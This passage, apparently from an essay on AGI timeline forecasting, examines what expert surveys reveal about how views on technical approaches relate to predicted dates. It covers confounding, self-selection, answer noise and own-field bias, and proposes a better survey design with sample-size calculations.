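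Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The scenarios involved either many narrow systems together or a single "broadly capable" system. The median estimate for a 50% chance was 10 years for narrow systems to do half of all tasks, 25 years for them to do 90%, and 32.5 years for a single system to do 90%. For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years in both cases.

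Gruetzemacher and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the wait varied with conference, job, region and gender. They modeled the logarithm of each person's wait, so a coefficient describes a proportional change. For a single system that can do 90% of tasks, the coefficient for attending HLAI was −0.687. If the logarithms are natural, attendees expected to wait about half as long (e^−0.687 ≈ 0.50) as otherwise similar people at the other conferences. In the four harder scenarios, this factor ranged from 0.46 to 0.54.

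For half of all tasks, the factor was 0.69 (p = 0.061). The abstract nevertheless says the conference had a significant effect on all forecasts, which is true only at the looser threshold of 0.1. The journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), is worded more carefully and reports that the groups had similar forecasts for the coming decade but diverged on the extreme scenarios. In it, the HLAI attendees' median forecast for 90% of tasks was 15 years away, compared with 25 for the whole sample.

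Even so, conference, job, region and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in the logarithms of the predicted waits. These percentages may be unreliable, because the preprint lists identical values for both 99% scenarios, and some of its values fall when another variable is added, which should be impossible in this kind of regression if the sample stays the same. If the percentages are roughly right, predictions varied far more among people at the same conference than between conferences.

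The survey didn't ask which approach would succeed. If it had, the HLAI attendees would probably have shown more support for biologically inspired and hybrid designs, given the conference's topic. Support for those designs would then have correlated with earlier predicted dates in the pooled answers. That correlation wouldn't show that believing in a hybrid design makes people expect AGI sooner, because it might come from whatever led optimists to attend the conference in Prague.

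AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public statements about human-level AI and finds that, as of 2015, AGI researchers expected it between about five and at least 60 years sooner than other AI researchers. The gap was smallest among the most optimistic people in each group. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers three explanations: optimists may choose to work on AGI, people may underestimate how long their own projects will take, or specialists may know something that others don't. The cause is hard to identify because all three would produce similar data. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that the first explanation, selection, accounts for at most about two decades of the gap, reasoning that the effect is probably no larger than the gap itself.

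### People who start with a date

In the model, a forecaster estimates the chance of each route, then its speed, and uses both to predict a date. Some people probably start with a date and choose a route that fits it. Suppose Ivan expects AGI by 2032 because several colleagues he respects do. When a survey asks how AGI will be developed, he ticks "scaling" because he thinks nobody has time to develop a replacement for it by then. His answers fit the expected link between route and date, even though his view of the route didn't influence his date.

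Ivan's inference is sound, and Fiona made the same one when her interviewer told her to imagine AGI by 2035. But an analyst can't tell from the correlation alone whether people reasoned from approach to date or from date to approach.

A date may also come from habit. Müller and Bostrom note that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when somebody asks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' median of 25 years for 90% of tasks and the 24 years for HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey fit this pattern, although Michie's respondents gave a median of 50 years in 1972. A researcher who habitually answers "25 years" will give the same answer after changing their mind about neural networks.

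*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a forum post about the AI Impacts surveys, argues that most AI researchers have no clear and self-consistent predictions. The large gap between their dates for those two milestones supports this, though different people gave the two sets of dates. If respondents would have named a rather different year on another day, the random part of their answers weakens any correlation. The usual formula is

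observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first answer × reliability of the second),

where reliability is the share of the variation in an answer that reflects a stable opinion. If half of the variation in both the route answers and the dates is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 will look like 0.2.

### Favoring one's own field

Experts may think too highly of the approach they work on, and this bias can remove the link between approach and predicted date. Suppose that neural network researchers all expect neural networks to produce AGI by about 2045, and that brain emulation researchers all expect emulation to produce it by about the same year. Both groups give early dates because each trusts its own work. Approach and date are then unrelated across the sample, even though each person's date depends on faith in a particular approach.

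Some evidence for such a bias comes from outside AGI forecasting. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, analysed two large technology surveys, one German and one Austrian. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were more optimistic, and the bias was stronger among top experts in business than among those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributes the bias to experts' personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to develop a technology and get people to adopt it.

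The evidence from research funding is more mixed. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefits of their expertise were at least as large as the harm from their bias. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li explains that a scientist comparing two applicants will on average prefer the one who works in the scientist's own area, though experts can also be biased against particular fields. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes a study in which reviewers were harsher about work close to their own expertise.

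The harsh reviewers may have known where to look for flaws. An AI researcher might likewise give a late date for a familiar approach after seeing its failures, and imagine that a rival approach has fewer. Tichy's finding is the most relevant because it concerns forecasts of technology rather than judgments of colleagues' proposals, but we can only guess whether AGI forecasters favor their own field. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to rate their expertise on the survey's questions as a whole, from 0 to 9 (the average was 5.85), but not their expertise in each approach, so the ratings couldn't have shown whether respondents favored their own.

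### A better test

A better survey would collect every number in the model. Each respondent would divide 100% among a few routes, then estimate the chance of AGI by several fixed years, assuming each route in turn is the one needed. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, but to show policymakers how timelines would change with investment or diplomacy.

The routes have to exclude one another, or the sum counts some futures twice. Genewein and colleagues offer a starting point. They describe the current paradigm as training large transformers on human-generated data and then fine-tuning them, which results in models that no longer change. They call a development an "evolution" of this paradigm if a large community already works on it with the most advanced models, and a "paradigm shift" if it requires something like a completely new architecture or optimization procedure.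 A survey could therefore offer four options:

- the current paradigm is enough, given more inputs
- it is enough with developments that many researchers already pursue, such as continual learning
- AGI needs a paradigm shift
- AGI will never exist

Respondents should choose the least demanding option that would work given enough time. A person who thinks both scaling and brain emulation would eventually work would then put that probability on scaling alone. The survey should also give examples of each option, to avoid the ambiguity of AAAI's "current AI approaches".

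The hardest question for respondents would be when a paradigm shift might deliver AGI. Genewein and colleagues think such shifts are inherently hard to predict, and likely to come once researchers reach the limits of the current paradigm. Respondents would be estimating how soon somebody will have an idea that respondents themselves can't describe, after a slowdown that may not happen. Many would guess, but a wide range of guesses would be informative because it would show that experts who agree about the approach can disagree mainly about when the shift will come.

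The survey should also ask separately for each person's overall probability of AGI by the same years. If Fiona's answers about routes imply 36% by 2035 but she states 60%, she probably based her stated forecast on something other than her views about routes. Asking a random half of the sample for the overall forecast first and the other half for the routes first would show whether people adjust one answer to fit the other.

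With these answers, the analyst could measure directly how much views on the route matter, for example by replacing everyone's route probabilities with the group average, keeping their conditional dates, and recalculating the forecasts. Fiona and George would then have the same forecast, so their whole disagreement was about the route. Fiona and Hannah would still differ, because they disagree only about how soon a replacement would arrive. If these three experts were the whole group, the average confidence in current methods would be about 53%, and the recalculated forecasts would be 41% for Fiona and 55% for Hannah.

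Surveying the same people again would remove the effect of differences between them that stay constant, such as temperament or original training. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares 296 machine learning researchers with a similar population surveyed in 2016. This comparison can show a change in average opinion, but not whether the people who gained confidence in scaling also moved their dates earlier. LEAP's panel is better suited to this. Its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to Murphy and colleagues, so they may be willing to give a dozen or more extra probabilities. Even a shift in one person's answers should be interpreted carefully, because an impressive new model could both raise their confidence in scaling and bring forward their dates for every other route.

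To deal with confounding, the analyst should compare each person with others from the same community, for instance by subtracting the community's average from each answer before calculating the correlation. In the made-up example of two conferences, this would remove the false seven-year gap and reveal the hidden one.

The number of people needed depends on how weak a link the researchers want to find. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation r at the one-in-20 threshold, a standard approximation is

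n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function that barely changes small correlations. A correlation of 0.2 requires about 194 respondents and one of 0.1 about 780. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the sample, so noisy answers are expensive. The true correlation of 0.4 that looked like 0.2 would have needed only 47 people if everyone had answered with perfect consistency.

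Suppose experts' central dates have a standard deviation of 19 years, the rough estimate for LEAP, and the sample splits into equal halves by confidence in scaling. A correlation of 0.2 then means that the halves' average dates differ by about eight years (0.2 × 2 × 19), and a correlation of 0.1 means about four.

These figures assume that everyone answers both questions. Some surveys, such as those by AI Impacts, give each person a random subset of the questions. If half of the sample sees each question, only a quarter will see both, and finding a correlation of 0.2 would take about 780 respondents instead of 194. Researchers who want separate results for different communities, such as academics and company employees, would need about 194 people from each to answer both questions.
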